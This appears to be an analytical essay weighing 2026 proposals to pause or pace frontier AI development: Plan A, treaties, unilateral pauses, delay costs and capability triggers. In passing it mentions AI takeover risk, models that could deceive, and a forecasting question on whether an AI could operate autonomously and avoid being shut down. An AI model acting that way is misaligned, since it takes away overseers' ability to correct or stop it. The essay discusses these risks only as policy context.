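*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board member wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft. He said that very unsophisticated intruders had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms. If a company later wanted to slow down because its AI was becoming dangerous, a rival could steal the work and carry on. He thinks better security would take at least months, possibly six to 12. He admitted that few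 people share his view.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

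This is an argument about what people can learn by waiting. It is convincing for alignment research but less so for other work. Companies could have used a pause in 2023 to improve security, and governments could have used it to learn how to verify a treaty. Amodei's reasoning also favours slowing down as late as possible, when models are most informative, but a misjudged delay does the most harm at that point.

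In a later essay he proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve future ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's timing model to estimate that this waiting period would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and that the 14-day version Anthropic has promised to try would delay it by about two weeks. The estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a rule that sounds strict can cause only a short delay.

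Lifland and his colleagues would go much further. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, they would resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China.

Their long-term proposal is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by a team that overlaps with the one behind *AI 2027*. It describes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists its four principles:

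- Buy time by forbidding very rapid progress driven by automated AI research.
- Make research public, including what the largest training data centres do.
- Let several companies in several countries reach a similar level.
- Make progress reversible, so that if the deal fails, each side can destroy the computing power the other has added since it began.

AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, though it does try to predict what would follow if governments adopted it. In its announcement, it describes the plan only as "plausible enough to aim for". A low probability is therefore not a strong objection to the plan, because people can reasonably recommend something they don't expect to happen. But they need to show that attempting it is better than the alternatives, including when the attempt fails halfway.

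The team included the detail because it thinks most AI policies look worse once someone tries to write a believable story in which they succeed. Adding detail may therefore reduce the writer's confidence, which is the opposite of the conjunction effect. It may not do the same for readers, who see only the finished story and not the versions that didn't work.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler treaty. It would halt dangerous advances until development can proceed safely, and let people keep using current, safe AI. Unlike Plan A, it sets no year for superintelligence.

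### What a delay could cost

The most obvious drawback of delaying AI is that people would go without the benefits it could bring in the meantime. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI prevented half of these deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, each year of delay would result in 30 million more deaths. About 8 billion people are alive today, so to offset those deaths, a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by roughly 30 million / 8 billion, or about 0.4 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by almost 4 points.

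In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 3%. On these assumptions, a one-year delay is worthwhile for that expert if it removes an eighth of the risk, but a ten-year delay isn't worthwhile even if it removes all of it. The median superforecaster put the risk at 0.38%, so even a one-year delay would have to remove nearly all of it to be worthwhile. The case for delay would be much stronger if future generations were counted, and weaker if AI's other benefits were. Whether a long delay is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on the probability of extinction, although Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can measure it well.

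A pause might also never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI depends on a wave of investment that a pause would probably end and that would be hard to restart. It also argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, thinks the fear of a permanent pause is greatly exaggerated. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters say. This is a strong reply to the fear of a permanent halt, but a pause meant to last a few years would still do harm if it lasted 20.

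Another worry is that limits on AI will give too much power to whoever enforces them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* predicts that Plan A will fail by its authors' standards and destroy things the critic cares about. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work reasonably well without its ban on openly available models. The author also accepted that the American and Chinese governments could start with Plan A and switch to a more authoritarian version, but pointed out that the same could happen under other plans. That is true, but a deal that has already given governments the means to monitor AI would make the switch easier.

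Another objection is that if one careful company stops, less careful rivals may keep going and take the lead. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks this objection works only against a company that stops whatever the others do. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he proposes that a company pause on its own terms, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if the others don't follow. This limits what the company can lose. Responding to the blogger Scott Alexander, Irving also denies that it is always easier to get companies to agree to a conditional pause than to get them to pause. Such an agreement is a promise to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies seldom do. His own plan seems to have a similar weakness, because the company would have to judge whether its rivals had really paused before deciding whether to resume.

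The remaining risk is preparing for the wrong future. As *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* points out, a measure that helps in one bad scenario can make another worse. For example, restricting advanced models to governments and trusted companies makes sense if the main danger is terrorists with AI, but if it is a small group seizing power, the restriction helps that group.

Plan A has a more specific version of this problem. It slows improvements in software but lets computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the new data centres to wooden buildings put up in the path of a fire. By the plan's own estimate, ten times the computing power makes a burst of AI self-improvement about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, such a burst would therefore be 5², or 25, times as fast, and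 a year's progress would take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the burst would be 5⁴, or about 600, times as fast, and the same progress would take less than a day.

To prevent this, Plan A puts nearly all American data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and Chinese ones in Canada, where the United States could. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat, because it would lose its own data centres in return. Whether the danger outweighs the plan's benefits depends on what would have happened without it. If disaster was 99% likely anyway, a faster burst hardly matters. But if the risk was 10% and a shortage of computers would have prevented any burst, the plan itself could cause the disaster.

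One proposal in the critique is to limit computing power first and improve software slowly. This keeps more options open, because governments could later allow more data centres if that turned out to be safer, but would be very reluctant to destroy ones they had already built. The drawback is that AI is probably easier to monitor when it improves through more computing power, because it can then write out its reasoning in words that people can read.

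People who expect slow progress object to the whole project because they see no reason to pay for protection against something that isn't coming soon. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls this the loudest objection and in some ways the best. A ban on very rapid progress would do little harm if progress was slow anyway, but moving data centres to Mongolia would be expensive however fast progress was.

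### Whether waiting would settle the matter

If a few more years would show who is right, waiting could be worth some risk. The Forecasting Research Institute studied this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other 11 were experts worried about AI. For eight weeks they read, argued and looked for questions, mostly ones that would be settled by 2030, whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

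The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

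One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would conclude before 2030 that an AI could operate on its own and avoid being shut down. A typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant were 22.7 percentage points apart, and the institute expected the answer to bring them only about 1.2 points closer.

The expected change is small partly because each side has already allowed for the results it thinks likely. In an invented example, the concerned group gives the finding an 80% chance, and would put the risk at 22% if it came and 12% if it didn't. The sceptics give the finding a 20% chance, and would put the risk at 0.4% if it came and 0.05% if it didn't. Weighted by these chances, the estimates average to 20% and 0.12%, which are the groups' current estimates. If the finding comes, the gap between the groups grows from 19.9 points to 21.6, and if it doesn't, the gap shrinks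 to about 12. If both groups had given the finding the same probability, the average gap afterwards would be the same as before, so a question can narrow the gap on average only if the groups expect different answers.

The groups also started from different views of the world. Sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly. Concerned participants noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as it was for many large mammals when humans reached their continents. AI test scores are unlikely to show which view is better.

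But the study doesn't show that waiting is useless. It had only 22 participants, who chose their questions in 2023, before most of the evidence on AI speeding up AI research existed. Waiting can also show when a capability arrives, even if it can't settle how dangerous that capability is. The groups' forecasts were also closer over a longer period and a wider range of harms. For severe harm from AI within a thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the median forecasts were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

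They may also disagree less about policy than about probability. Many sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high, and one thought that a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same response as a 25% chance. That is reasonable for precautions with few drawbacks, but harder to defend for a long delay. In the calculation above, for someone who put the risk at 20%, a ten-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it removed about a fifth of that risk. At 0.12%, even a one-year delay would lose more lives than it could save.

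### Observed and expected capability

A company or government can agree in advance to act when AI reaches a certain level of capability, so it doesn't have to choose a date. The rule can apply once someone observes that level, or as soon as someone expects AI to reach it.

One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy applies when the company either observes or expects AI to have doubled the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have brought before. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the decision on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not on the performance of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment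 is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model, while the filing is about where the research is heading.

The argument for acting on expectations is that observations come late. If a company needs six months of results to be sure its pace has doubled, it will by then have made a year's worth of progress at the old rate. According to Zinner, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it happened. A trigger also has to leave enough time to put the precaution in place. If better security takes 12 months and superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving sooner, a company that waits for clear signs will be too late at least a third of the time.

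Observed triggers are easier for outsiders to check, but they can still lead to arguments over tiny differences. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, but no measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

An expected trigger depends on a forecast, and the forecasters may be responding to a good story about the future. A company can also delay the trigger by forecasting slower progress, or forecast an early trigger to impress investors. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any of this is happening, because Anthropic redacted forecasts for its future models from METR's public assessment, and the filing doesn't identify the models or give their expected dates. It would help if companies gave their forecasts to an outside evaluator in advance, so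 that someone could later compare them with the results.

Either kind of trigger is useful only if it leads to action. Anthropic's plans at this threshold include recording important AI development work, searching for threats from staff and AI systems, and testing its safeguards more thoroughly, but they don't include a pause. The company says it can't commit alone to the stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry.

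### How much each proposal depends on one scenario

The proposals differ in how many assumptions have to be true for them to work. The table starts with those that depend least on a particular account of the future.

| Proposal | What has to be true for it to help |
|---|---|
| Policies that are useful even if the risk is negligible (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Almost nothing about future AI |
| Outside evaluators inside AI companies (Amodei) | Evaluators can find problems, and someone acts on what they find |
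| Early preparation for many challenges (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | AI may speed up change so much that some decisions can't wait |
| A pause on algorithms until security improves (Christiano, in Patel) | Very powerful AI may come soon, theft would prevent a later slowdown, and companies can fix their security |
| A pause by one company that ends if others don't follow (Irving) | Others might follow, and the company can tell whether they have |
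| A treaty that halts dangerous advances (Scher and colleagues) | Superintelligence would be very dangerous, and the major powers agree and can detect cheating |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | The same conditions hold, the threat to destroy data centres is credible, and rapid growth in computing power does not make a collapse of the deal too dangerous |

The order is a matter of judgment, and proposals near the top aren't necessarily better. A policy that would be worthwhile even if AI posed no danger may do very little if the danger is large. Governments may be unlikely to agree to a treaty, but one might prevent a catastrophe that no evaluator could stop.

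Some parts of the lower proposals could also work alone. Public research could make it easier to find dangerous AI systems even if no data centre moved to Mongolia, and better protection against theft would be useful whether superintelligence arrived in 2027 or 2040. A government that thinks Plan A as a whole is unlikely can still adopt those parts.
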